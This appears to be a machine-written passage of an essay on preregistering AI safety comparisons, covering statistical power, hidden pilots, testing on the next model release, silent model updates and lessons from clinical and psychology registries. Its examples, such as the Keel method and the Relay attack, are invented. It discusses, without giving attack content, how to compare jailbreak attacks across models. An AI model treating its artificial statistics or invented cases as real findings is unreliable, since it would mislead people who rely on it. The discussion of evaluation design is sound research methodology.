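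If the differences between the methods follow a normal distribution, a t-test would need only about 24 benchmarks to have the same power as the sign test, because it uses the size of each difference and not just its sign. But one benchmark with an enormous difference can distort a t-test, while the sign test gives that benchmark the same weight as any other.

These calculations assume that the benchmarks are independent, so that a win on one doesn't make a win on another more likely. Safety benchmarks are rarely independent in this sense. If every pair of wins has correlation ρ, n benchmarks provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

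n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between benchmark results is only 0.1, 37 benchmarks are equivalent to 37/4.6, or about 8, independent ones. A method that is no better than its rival would then win on at least 24 of the 37 roughly 22% of the time, instead of the 4.9% expected if the results were independent. Adding benchmarks helps little, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.1 = 10 independent ones.

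Scores on different benchmarks are also correlated because they come from the same trained models. If the team trained one model with each method, a lucky training run for Keel could raise its score on all 37 benchmarks. Averaging five runs reduces this problem, but the result still applies to only one base model. The protocol excludes benchmarks that share many requests, which should also help, but the team can't know in advance how much correlation will remain. It could estimate the correlation from earlier comparisons of other methods and plan a stricter threshold.

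### Amendments and deviations

Plans often have to change. Lange and colleagues recommend adding justified amendments to a registered protocol and listing all deviations when the study is complete. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), which reports a series of machine-learning experiments, follows a strict version of this practice. Its rules require any amendment to be archived before the affected data exist, and forbid lowering thresholds or adding seeds after seeing data.

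Software can enforce part of a plan. For *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a program refused to run the experiment unless the protocol file exactly matched the committed copy. The researchers planned to run three conditions on each of five subjects, but one of the 15 combinations kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, they wrote in the deviations log that they would record the result as missing if it failed again. The fifth attempt failed, and they recorded the result as missing. They set this rule late, but before they knew how the last attempt would end.

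A plan that depends on people or software behaving as intended can fail. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) planned for its researchers to see no results until all sixty training runs had finished. But their software evaluated each run as it ended, and they looked at the outcomes before correcting a total in their records from 1,224 to 2,448. The paper discloses both events and says the results led to no change in the scientific protocol. The protocol did not prevent the early look, but it gave the researchers a specific departure to disclose, and readers can judge how much it matters.

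Readers also need to know who recorded the date. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the exact second at which the researchers froze their protocol, but the only record of that time is in their own private repository. The paper also gives a hash, but a hash published with the results can't show that the protocol came first. The researchers acknowledge that the date has no independent record, and that they already knew from two earlier studies which direction the result was likely to take. A public registry would have provided an independent record of the date, but the researchers would still have known the likely direction of the result.

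### Piloting before registration

The most serious weakness of preregistration is that a team can explore widely, find a version that works and register only that one. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report the number of pilots and state that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that an auditable record makes lying riskier. Honest researchers may also undercount, particularly if they never thought of their early attempts as pilots.

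Hidden pilots do the most damage when they use the test data. Suppose Keel is no better than DPO and the team privately tries five versions of it on the 37 benchmarks. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 24 wins is 1 − 0.951⁵ ≈ 22%. If the team then registers that version and repeats the test with the same models and benchmarks, it will almost certainly pass again. If the registered test uses new, independent benchmarks, the chance of passing by luck is back to 4.9%, no matter how many versions the team tried.

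New test data therefore protect readers better than an honest count of pilots, although the count still helps readers judge how narrow the claim is. A result for the best of 31 versions of Keel supports that version, not the general idea behind it. Anyone can use a public benchmark, so only the team knows whether it has already done so. This is the main reason to test on a model that nobody has released yet.

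The table shows how the Keel protocol handles choices that depend on the data and could produce a false winner. "Blocks" means a team following the protocol cannot make the choice. "Exposes" means the team can still make it, but readers can detect it. "Misses" means the team can make it and readers would see no trace.

| Choice | Effect of the protocol | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a benchmark that Keel lost | Blocks | Later faults don't remove a benchmark from the main analysis |
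| Switching the judge, outcome or average | Blocks | The protocol names one of each |
| Deciding how to count refusals and empty replies | Blocks | The rule applies to both methods |
| Repeating an unlucky final run | Blocks | The team has to average seeds 1 to 5 |
| Rewriting the hypothesis | Exposes | Readers can compare it with the registered wording |
| Replacing the base model | Exposes | A dated amendment has to explain the change |
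| Shelving the study after a loss | Exposes | The registry has an entry with no matching paper |
| Leaving out a strong rival | Exposes in part | Readers can see who is missing, but not whether the team tried that method first |
| Giving Keel more than 20 tuning trials | Misses | Only complete run logs would show the extra trials |
| Testing Keel on the 37 benchmarks before registration | Misses | Readers have only the team's word |

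Even the choices a protocol rules out remain possible if the team doesn't follow it. If the team drops a registered benchmark without saying so, a reader can easily discover this, but only by comparing the protocol with the paper.

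## Committing to a study when models are replaced every few weeks

A team can remove most of the doubt about hidden pilots by registering a test on a model that hasn't been released yet. This also helps keep the study current, because newer models have often replaced the ones in a study by the time it appears.

### Outdated models and hidden trials

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models and recorded the newest model in each. That model had been out for a median of 474 days when the publication appeared. In 2026, 97% of the publications whose model had a known successor came out after the successor did. Peer review explains only part of the delay, because for 81% of the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received them. The newest models in preprints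 were more recent, with a median age of 218 days.

Researchers switch to newer models, but not fast enough to keep up with releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the average lag between a model's release and the publication of a medical study using it grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families, the lag would have reached about 33 months.

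*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the tested models trailed in capability rather than in time. The median paper tested a model about 10 points behind the best public one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates because only 18.4% of the full texts gave one. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.5 points. They also point out that a result from an older model may still be true of newer ones. But a reader can't assume this, and a protocol tied to one named model may produce a careful answer about a system that few people still use.

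When a study uses a model that is already available, researchers can test it privately before registering a protocol. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports two pilot tests of methods for shrinking language models. The researchers committed their hypotheses and success criteria to a repository, and later ran both pilots and wrote both verdicts within about 15 minutes. The paper calls the timestamp "a record, not a gate". Nothing suggests that the researchers had run the tests before, but anyone could run a test this short first and register it afterwards.

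### Registering a test on the next model

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose a way around both problems:

1. Settle the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model that comes out after registration.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

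The rule for selecting models must be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies. Researchers can name families of models and add conditions, such as a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a limit on unusable answers. They should also decide in advance what to do if a provider launches a new family or discontinues an old one.

The proposal targets p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, in studies that use language models to label data. Thomas and colleagues therefore tested it on two labelling tasks with no true effect. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The researchers assumed that people had written all the reviews, because large language models were not yet widely available to the public, and counted a false effect if a model labelled 3% or more as AI. In the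 other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs, and the researchers counted a false effect if a model picked it in 53% or more.

The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The configurations differed in wording, examples, randomness and whether the model saw one item at a time or ten. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect, the researchers checked whether it did so again on the next model that gave usable answers. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, after testing earlier models. The first eligible model after that was xAI's Grok 4.20.

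| Test | False effects | Gone on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Registered run, both tasks (included above) | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The seven false effects in the registered run came from GPT 5.4, which was not on the registered list of pilot models. This makes little difference, because all five false effects from its predecessor, GPT 5.3, also disappeared on Grok 4.20.

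A researcher might deliberately register the configuration with the highest false rate on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of false effects still disappeared under either strategy. Within each provider's models, at least half disappeared, though some of these subsets contained few cases.

Thomas and colleagues also checked that the procedure still detected real effects, since one that never detected anything would remove every false effect too. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. After one model had detected such an effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did on a new sample of pairs. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size, but this doesn't rule out a small loss of power.

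### How much of this was noise

These results seem to show that a configuration that misleads one model rarely misleads the next. But the paper's full results also show how often any configuration crossed the threshold, whatever had happened on the previous model:

| Task | Usable combinations of model and configuration | Crossed the threshold | Crossed again on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
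| Peer reviews | 197 | 23 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 184 | 44 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

In the diary task, a configuration that had just produced a false effect was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next model. Most of these effects look like noise near the threshold, so there was little to carry over. With 100 pairs, each changed answer moves the rate by one point, and a model that answered at random with even odds would reach 53% about 31% of the time. As Thomas and colleagues note, a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and only two of the 184 combinations reached it. Across both tasks, 25 of the 67 false effects lay exactly on the threshold, so one answer fewer would have removed each of them.

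In the peer reviews, by contrast, false effects recurred at about twice the 12% base rate, although this rests on only six cases. Some were clearly specific to one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled no reviews as AI when given them one at a time, but 11% to 13% in batches of ten. The next model with usable answers labelled none of the batched reviews as AI.

The protocol still helps, mainly because the researcher has to commit to one configuration. A researcher free to choose among all 11 configurations could have found a false effect in the diary task on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers, and in the review task on 12 of 19. But a configuration picked for its false effect on one model produced a false effect on the next model only about a quarter of the time. Thomas and colleagues also attribute the protection to commitment. Waiting for a newer model without committing would not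 be enough, since four of the six models released after their registration still allowed at least one false effect.

A 25% rate of false results is far too high for a confirmatory test, where the usual limit is 5%. The rate is high largely because the researchers chose a lenient threshold to detect small shifts. A team that adopts the protocol should use an ordinary significance test and more than 100 items.

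The study also leaves open whether a new model protects better than new data. Every model received the same 100 items in each task, and the researchers compared a new model with a new sample only for real effects. A cautious team would change both, since new items should remove luck in the choice of items and a new model should remove quirks such as Sonnet 4.6's trouble with batches.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two tasks, both with yes-or-no answers, and that a researcher could register many configurations and publish the one that worked. They used the registry AsPredicted, which, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada, flags registrations that are too similar and links those for similar studies made within days of each other. This is a partial safeguard, because someone could still spread registrations over several registries.

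### When a model counts as released

The protocol depends on nobody having used the model before registration, which is hard to guarantee. The researchers accessed all the models through OpenRouter, which dates Grok 4.20 to 31 March 2026, six days after they registered. But xAI was already selling a beta version to developers by 12 March, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

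Nothing suggests that the researchers tried the beta, and it may have differed from the final model. But another team could have used the beta to choose a favourable configuration, then registered a test on the final model before its official release. A safer rule would exclude any model that outsiders could use before registration, including as a beta or preview. This rule still wouldn't stop a developer's own staff, or evaluators with early access, from trying a model first.

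The release date also doesn't settle which model a study tested. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2* dates a second version to 7 April, one week after the first, and the name "Grok 4.20" fits both. OpenRouter lists scores for each version. Without reasoning, the first scored 69.6% on a test of telecom customer service and the second scored 59.9%, while most of the other scores differed by less than 4 points.

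### Applying the idea to safety methods

Thomas and colleagues tested ways of prompting a model to label data, so we are inferring that their protocol would also work for comparing safety methods. It should suit methods that need only a model's ordinary interface, such as system prompts and many jailbreaks. A team can freeze the attacks, requests and judge, then run everything on the new model within days. To compare two judging prompts, it can run both on the next model and check the results against human labels collected in advance.

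The wait for a single eligible model is short. Between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher who registered a study on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next one (median 10.3). If only Anthropic's models had been eligible, the average would have been about 28 days.

But a comparison of attacks needs several models, because an attack's lead varies from model to model. The second experiment on Relay, the invented attack, required 16. At the pace in the study, with 19 releases in 293 days, they would take about eight months to appear, and some of the first might be gone by the end. With four models the team could finish in about two months, but by the earlier approximation it could reliably detect only leads of about 2.8 × 10 / √4 = 14 points instead of 7. The registered rule might read:

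> We will test Relay and its three rivals on the first four general-purpose chat models that the named providers release after registration. We will exclude any model that outsiders could use earlier in any form, including a preview. We will record the full version identifier, the host and the dates, and finish testing each model within three days. If the four attacks together succeed on fewer than 5% of requests, we will report that model as inconclusive and add the next eligible one.

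The last sentence deals with models that resist every attack and so can't be used to tell good attacks from bad ones. It counts all four attacks together, so the team can't discard a model just because Relay lost. By contrast, Fukui's pilot rule for choosing a Qwen model favoured models on which the safety instruction would look effective.

Safety fine-tuning fits less well. Researchers need a model's weights to train it with their own methods, which rules out most releases from the four providers in the study. They could register a study of the next open-weight model of a certain size, with a fixed tuning procedure like the one for Keel and DPO, but that comparison needs 50 training runs for a single base model.

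Interpretability tools are also often specific to one model. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model's activations doesn't work on another's, so researchers would have to train a new one and label its features again. They could register a training recipe, a list of concepts and a measure, but not a prediction about a particular feature. Probes are easier to retrain because they need little compute, but they also require access to the model's activations.

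A harder problem is what to conclude when a method fails on the new model. In the labelling tasks there was no true effect, so a result that disappeared had to be false. But an attack may really have worked better than its rivals on older models and then stopped working because the developer trained the new one against it. Running the same comparison with fresh requests on the older models would help to tell these cases apart:

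| Relay's lead on older models, fresh requests | Relay's lead on new models | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The lead extends beyond the models used to develop Relay |
| Holds | Disappears | The lead was real, but newer models differ |
| Disappears | Disappears | The original lead was probably a false positive |
| Disappears | Holds | Unclear, and worth another test |

Both tests need to be large enough to distinguish an effect that has disappeared from one that is just not statistically significant. The older models also have to be unchanged. A team can ensure this by keeping a copy of the weights, but often can't check it for a model on a provider's servers.

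### When a model changes or disappears

Providers often offer both an alias, such as the name of a model family, and a pinned identifier for one version. An alias can keep the same name while pointing to a new version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers in the study offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only five documented one that users could pin.

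Even with a pinned identifier, researchers have to trust the provider that it still refers to the same model. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. A provider can also change the system prompt, safety filters or other software around a model without changing its weights, and a new filter could affect a comparison of attacks as much as a new model could.

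Several studies have found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a pinned version of GPT-4o to examine how far an AI agent's preferences follow those of the model that evaluates it. The researchers found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. They consider a silent update to the model the only plausible explanation. But the June result was exactly zero every time, which a fault in the surrounding software could also produce.

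A team can watch for changes cheaply if the provider returns the model's probabilities for the next word or word fragment. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x", averaged the logarithms of these probabilities, and tested whether the averages had shifted. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in their experiments, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. The method can't tell new weights from new software or hardware, so a detected change doesn't necessarily affect safety. Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter returned the probabilities it requires.

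A protocol could require this check before and after the main runs. The team could also run all methods in random order within a few days, so that an update is unlikely to affect one method more than another. If the team tests Relay in May and the rivals in June, an update in between could create or hide a lead.

The team should also name the host, because companies can serve the same model differently. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't. Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran an open-weight OpenAI model, while Groq did not. An attack that succeeds on one host could therefore fail on another.

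Providers also withdraw models, sometimes in the middle of a study. A program that calls a retired model may keep running without an error. xAI's *Release Notes* describe how the company redirected requests for retired image and speech models to newer ones. The team should therefore check the model name returned with each response, and the protocol should say what happens if a model is withdrawn before the study ends. The team could finish on another host if the version and filters match, or drop the model for all methods and replace it with the next one on a reserve list. It shouldn't keep the dropped model's results for only the methods it had already tested.

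Another host may keep a model available for a while after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. The hosting company Replicate offers a stronger guarantee, because it identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available. Most closed models, however, cannot be used again once they are retired. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, which makes it difficult or impossible to repeat a comparison that used GPT-4 as the judge.

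Open-weight judges avoid this problem, since researchers can store the weights. For closed models under test, a team can at least save every response with its date and version identifier. Others could then rescore the responses with a different judge after the model is withdrawn, though they couldn't generate new ones.

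## Whether protocols change what researchers report

A protocol curbs selective reporting only if researchers follow it, or if readers notice when they don't. AI safety has too few registered comparisons to show how often either happens. Medicine and psychology have used advance plans for longer, and researchers in those fields have compared the results of studies with and without them.

### Heart trials before and after a public registry

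*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure meant to decide the trial. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did.

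ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare their outcomes, opened in 2000. None of the earlier trials had registered there before publication, and all of the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin think this explains much of the change, because researchers could previously measure several outcomes and present the most successful one as primary. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to present those results as primary, 12 to 14 trials would have counted as successes, depending on whether the 12 include the 2 with a primary benefit. That is 48% to 56%, close to the earlier rate.

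So switching outcomes could have produced the earlier rate, but this evidence doesn't show that it did. Registration and publication date coincide completely in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin argue against several alternatives. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo before and after (60% and 64%), so the later treatments were not tested against tougher comparisons in that respect. They also discuss a shortage of effective new heart drugs, which is harder to rule out. Reporting became stricter in other ways too. The share of papers that accounted for patients in a flow diagram rose from 17% to 56%.

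According to the paper's list of trials, 18 of the 25 later ones received their first funding before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Registration may have stopped these teams from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have shaped their original plans.

Total mortality offers a rough check on whether the treatments themselves had become less successful, because deaths are harder to redefine than outcomes such as the narrowing of an artery. Five of the 24 earlier trials that reported total mortality found a benefit, compared with at most one of the 25 later ones. A clear drop would suggest that the treatments had become less successful, but these counts are too small to establish one (p = 0.29).

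### Registered and unregistered studies in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compares 71 registered reports in psychology, which journals accepted before any results existed, with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is implausible on its face. If t is the share of hypotheses that are true, and tests use the usual 5% significance level, the expected share of positive results is:

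t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need 96% power to get positive results 96% of the time. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology is known for low power, so researchers have probably under-reported negative results. With 80% power, a rate of 44% would mean that about 52% of the hypotheses were true, which is easier to believe. The calculation is approximate because the comparison also counted partial support as positive.

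The 52-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of a written plan. Authors may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt or for repeating earlier studies, and reviewers may improve the design before the study starts. Unlike ordinary preregistration, a registered report also comes with the journal's promise to publish, which removes a reason to shelve a negative result. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, noted that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended, and set out to match registered reports more closely with ordinary papers.

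A later comparison excluded registered reports. Researchers took 193 preregistered psychology studies that had won a prize or badge for preregistration and paired each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited similar literature.

| | Preregistered | Unregistered | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% | No |
| Average effect size (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 | No |
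| Sample size based on a power analysis | 55% | 23% | Yes |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 | Yes |
| Average time in review | 258 days | 269 days | No |

Vaccaro cites this comparison as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but it found no significant difference in effect size or in the rate of null results. It also doesn't show that preregistration has no effect, because the 99% confidence interval for the rate of positive results in preregistered studies runs from about 55% to 79%. The rates for the two groups were also calculated differently. The researchers took one result for each registered hypothesis in the preregistered studies, but nearly every result not labelled as a check or as exploratory in the others.

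Equal rates of positive results can also hide a large difference in reliability. In this invented example, half of all hypotheses are true:

| | Preregistered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that get a positive result | 75% | 50% |
| False hypotheses that get a positive result | 5% | 30% |
| Positive results overall | 40% | 40% |
| Positive results that are false | 6% | 38% |

The preregistered studies had larger samples, which should help them detect real effects. But the result stayed the same when the researchers controlled for sample size, so they consider this explanation minor.

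Matching studies by topic and year doesn't make their researchers alike. People who preregister may be more careful to begin with, and might have used power analyses and larger samples anyway. Only random assignment would separate the effect of writing a plan from the effect of these differences between researchers.

AI researchers could run such an experiment fairly cheaply. Organisers could give teams two copies of the same safety method under different names, ask which works better, and have a random half of the teams write a protocol first. Any reported winner would be a false positive, because the methods are identical. If 25% of the teams without a protocol and 5% of the teams with one reported a winner, about 46 teams per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups.

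### Whether researchers keep to their plans

Researchers often leave parts of a study out of the paper. One team compared the original questionnaires of psychology experiments with the published papers and found that about 40% of the studies did not fully report their experimental conditions and about 70% left out outcomes. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones and about three times as likely to be statistically significant. The team needed the questionnaires to make this comparison. A public protocol gives readers a similar record, though someone still has to check the paper against it.

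Some researchers may depart from a plan because they misunderstand its purpose. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes how six doctoral students in machine learning used a two-part protocol while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers, with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. They fixed the problem and metric before training, and described the finished model before testing it. One student first wanted to register two versions of the task, and several needed reminders to commit to a single choice.

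Hofman and colleagues then asked the students what they would do if the model did worse on the test data than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as trying other settings or combinations of variables, and two of them thought they should be able to keep updating the registration. Only six students took part and the question was hypothetical, but they had all just gone through the protocol with its designers. A safety team could easily make the same mistake by repairing a defence after a bad test and reporting the second score as though it were the first.

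The plan did restrain one student, who had registered a way to fill in missing answers and kept to it despite later preferring another. That may have made the model slightly worse, but the student couldn't choose the method that gave the better score.

Departures from a protocol cause less trouble when researchers also report the original analysis. In the matched comparison of psychology studies, the researchers decided to exclude one type of hypothesis after they had registered their plan. They reported both analyses, and the results hardly differed (p = 0.96 and p = 0.98).

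How a paper describes its registration date also matters. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their audit of how far the models in published evaluations lag behind the best ones, and they list their deviations. They state that the registration was time-stamped before they posted the manuscript, but that alone doesn't show that it came before the data.

### Machine learning's own trial

Machine-learning researchers have tried reviewing plans instead of results. After a small trial at a computer-vision conference in 2019, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues organised a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences (*The pre-registration experiment*, 2020). Authors submitted papers without results, reviewers judged the arguments and experimental design, and the experiments were run after acceptance. The organisers called this preregistration, but Hofman and colleagues point out that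 most other fields would call such papers registered reports.

The proceedings from NeurIPS (2020) contain 23 completed papers on subjects such as video generation, hand-pose estimation and reinforcement learning. Many of the titles refer to a new method, so researchers mostly used the format to evaluate new methods for the first time, not to compare established ones. Two papers dealt with robustness, which was probably the closest subject to AI safety in the collection.

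The organisers repeated the workshop in 2021. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the 2020 round successful and reported a number of requests for another. A participant in the 2019 trial had described its talks and discussion as "really inspiring" in a blog post, *ICCV workshop on pre-registration in computer vision*. The 2021 programme included a short panel on the earlier authors' experience. The workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals for that year, including one on how to evaluate methods that identify which inputs matter to a model.

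Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux wrote in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) that the 2019 and 2021 workshops had seemingly led to neither publications nor a change in practice. They overlooked a second volume of proceedings, which Albanie, Henriques and colleagues introduced in *Preface* (2022), but they seem to have been right about practice. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI venues still did not require preregistration, and argues that they should.

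Several things probably kept the format from spreading. Hofman and colleagues note that registered reports need teams of qualified reviewers, which makes them harder to organise than a time-stamped document. Authors also had to wait, as in 2021, when they submitted proposals by 19 September, received decisions on 22 October and had until 7 May to deliver results. And a workshop could not change the field's practice of rewarding papers for beating the previous best score, which the organisers saw as the underlying problem.

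Most later proposals are less demanding. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, drafted registration questions for different kinds of language-processing study, though they also favoured registered reports. Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could commit dated forms to their code repository. Vaccaro asks conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard for experiments on AI agents. Individual researchers such as Fukui, Mahale and Chen have registered studies without any venue requiring it.

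### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that AI research has enough theory to supply hypotheses worth registering. Lange and colleagues mention a case where theory did supply one, in which researchers flipped coins 350,757 times to test a physical model's prediction that tossed coins tend to land on the side they started on. No theory predicts by how many points one fine-tuning method should beat another, but researchers can draw hypotheses from earlier, smaller studies, as they do for drug trials.

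A related worry is that registration will discourage exploration. Søgaard and colleagues, who present the arguments as a dialogue, give the example of a study of a multilingual model. The study found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures, but the researchers could hardly have known beforehand which features would matter. One reply is that such work is exploratory and needs no registration. Søgaard and colleagues also ask what happens if registration becomes a mark of prestige and supervisors steer students away from exploring. This risk seems remote in a field where nearly all comparisons are exploratory, and editors can reduce it by valuing both kinds of work, as Lange and colleagues recommend.

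A rigid plan might even encourage selection. In another example from Søgaard and colleagues, Ann and Bob both expect one training technique to beat its rivals, and both find that a rival does better. Ann reports the unexpected winner as though she had predicted it. Bob looks for other datasets until his favourite wins. Bob's paper is worse because it misleads readers about which technique works, while Ann's misleads them about what she predicted. If a protocol left Ann no acceptable way to report her discovery, she might behave like Bob. A protocol can avoid this by letting her relabel the finding as exploratory, while still requiring her to report that her registered hypothesis failed.

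Strobl and Leisch doubt that anyone can say what population a set of datasets represents. A team can answer them by defining a narrower population. The protocol for Keel and DPO, for example, draws benchmarks at random from a named index. This supports a claim about the index but not about every harmful request a model might receive, since no one knows how well the index represents those. The objection therefore limits what researchers can conclude from a confirmatory study, and it applies equally to unregistered comparisons, where researchers often don't say what population they have in mind.

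Plans also take time, which matters in a fast field. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration overall but reported that it can cause stress and lengthen projects. Registered reports add a wait for approval, which lasted nearly five weeks after the submission deadline in the 2021 workshop. At the pace of releases in the study of the next-model protocol, about two new eligible models would have come out in that time. Ordinary preregistration doesn't have this delay because nobody has to approve the plan. Writing the plan still takes work, but the team would have to make most of the same decisions eventually.

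Søgaard and colleagues also suggest that advance review may save little when experiments are cheap, because researchers get quick feedback anyway. The reply in their dialogue is that larger models make experiments more expensive. Both points apply to AI safety. Advance review makes little sense for a $40 test of an attack, but it could save a lot if a fine-tuning comparison needs 50 training runs and a reviewer notices that the main rival method is missing.

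A measure can be registered in advance and still be invalid. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study of how many reposts a social media post will receive. A model that only predicted whether a post would get at least 10 reposts reached nearly 100% accuracy, because few posts get that many. A model that predicted the actual number explained only about 35% of the variation. Registering the first task would have stopped researchers from switching to it after seeing the results, but the score would still have been misleading. So would a safety score from a registered benchmark full of harmless requests. Researchers need to check validity separately before registering a measure, for example by having people read a sample of the items or testing whether the measure can distinguish a model known to be safe from one known to be unsafe.

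Finally, researchers can register a study and never publish it. Kaplan and Irvin found no main publication for 10 of the 84 large heart trials they looked up. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that preregistration could make publication bias worse if journals still prefer positive results, because researchers would then register only hypotheses likely to succeed. They imagine Hippocrates examining soldiers with two hypotheses in mind, noticing that one looks wrong, and registering only the other, so that readers never learn about the one he dropped.

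This is a form of hidden piloting, and registering a study before collecting data would prevent it. Søgaard and colleagues reply that each dataset could then support only one registered study, and few papers on language processing introduce new data. That would seriously limit researchers who depend on a few public datasets, but it matters less for research on attacks on language models, where a team can write new requests or wait for a new model. A public registry at least lets readers see that a registered study existed, even if the team shelves it.

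### A registry for AI safety experiments

In the 2020s, a forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, proposed a registry where researchers would submit protocols in advance. Ideally, the registry would be linked to a journal that guaranteed publication whatever the result. The proposal was meant to save other teams from repeating failed ideas. The author also thought that automated researchers might one day use thousands of small negative results to forecast how AI systems will behave.

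The author had many doubts about the registry. A failed project is weak evidence against a technique if the researchers did the work badly, so someone would have to check the quality, and the people best able to do that may have better uses for their time. Some safety research would stay private. Listing dangerous research could point novices towards it, but so could leaving visible gaps. A researcher who registers a study and then doesn't publish it might reveal that the result was dangerous. Researchers might also be unwilling to write up negative results for a venue that their colleagues don't respect.

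The author concluded that the idea "doesn't seem like a very good idea" given its costs and chances of success, and suggested cheaper steps instead. Respected researchers could publicly support publishing negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

Most of these costs come from the journal and its reviewers. A registry that only stores dated plans doesn't need anyone to judge their quality, and general registries such as the Open Science Framework already exist. AI safety researchers could create a searchable list of planned studies there for very little money by agreeing on a common tag. Authors can keep a plan private until they are ready to release it, which helps when the topic is dangerous or they fear that rivals will copy the idea. The tag would not give anyone a reason to write up a failure, so the suggested grants would still be useful.

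### Protocols and the alternatives

Researchers have other ways to limit choices that depend on results. They can run a multiverse analysis, leave the comparison to people with no stake in it, or write fresh test items that nobody has used. Each deals with different problems:

| Problem | Preregistration | Registered report | Multiverse analysis | Neutral authors | Fresh test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
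| Picking benchmarks, judges or metrics after seeing results | Exposes it | Exposes it | Shows how much the choice matters | Reduce the motive | No help |
| Developing a method on the test items | No help | No help | No help | Reduce the motive | Prevent it |
| Tuning rival methods less | Exposes part of it | Reviewers can object to the plan | Helps only if it varies the tuning | Largely prevent it | No help |
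| Shelving an unfavourable study | Exposes it, if public | Largely prevents it | No help | Reduce the motive | No help |
| Relying on a poor measure | No help | Reviewers can object | Helps if measures disagree | No help | No help |

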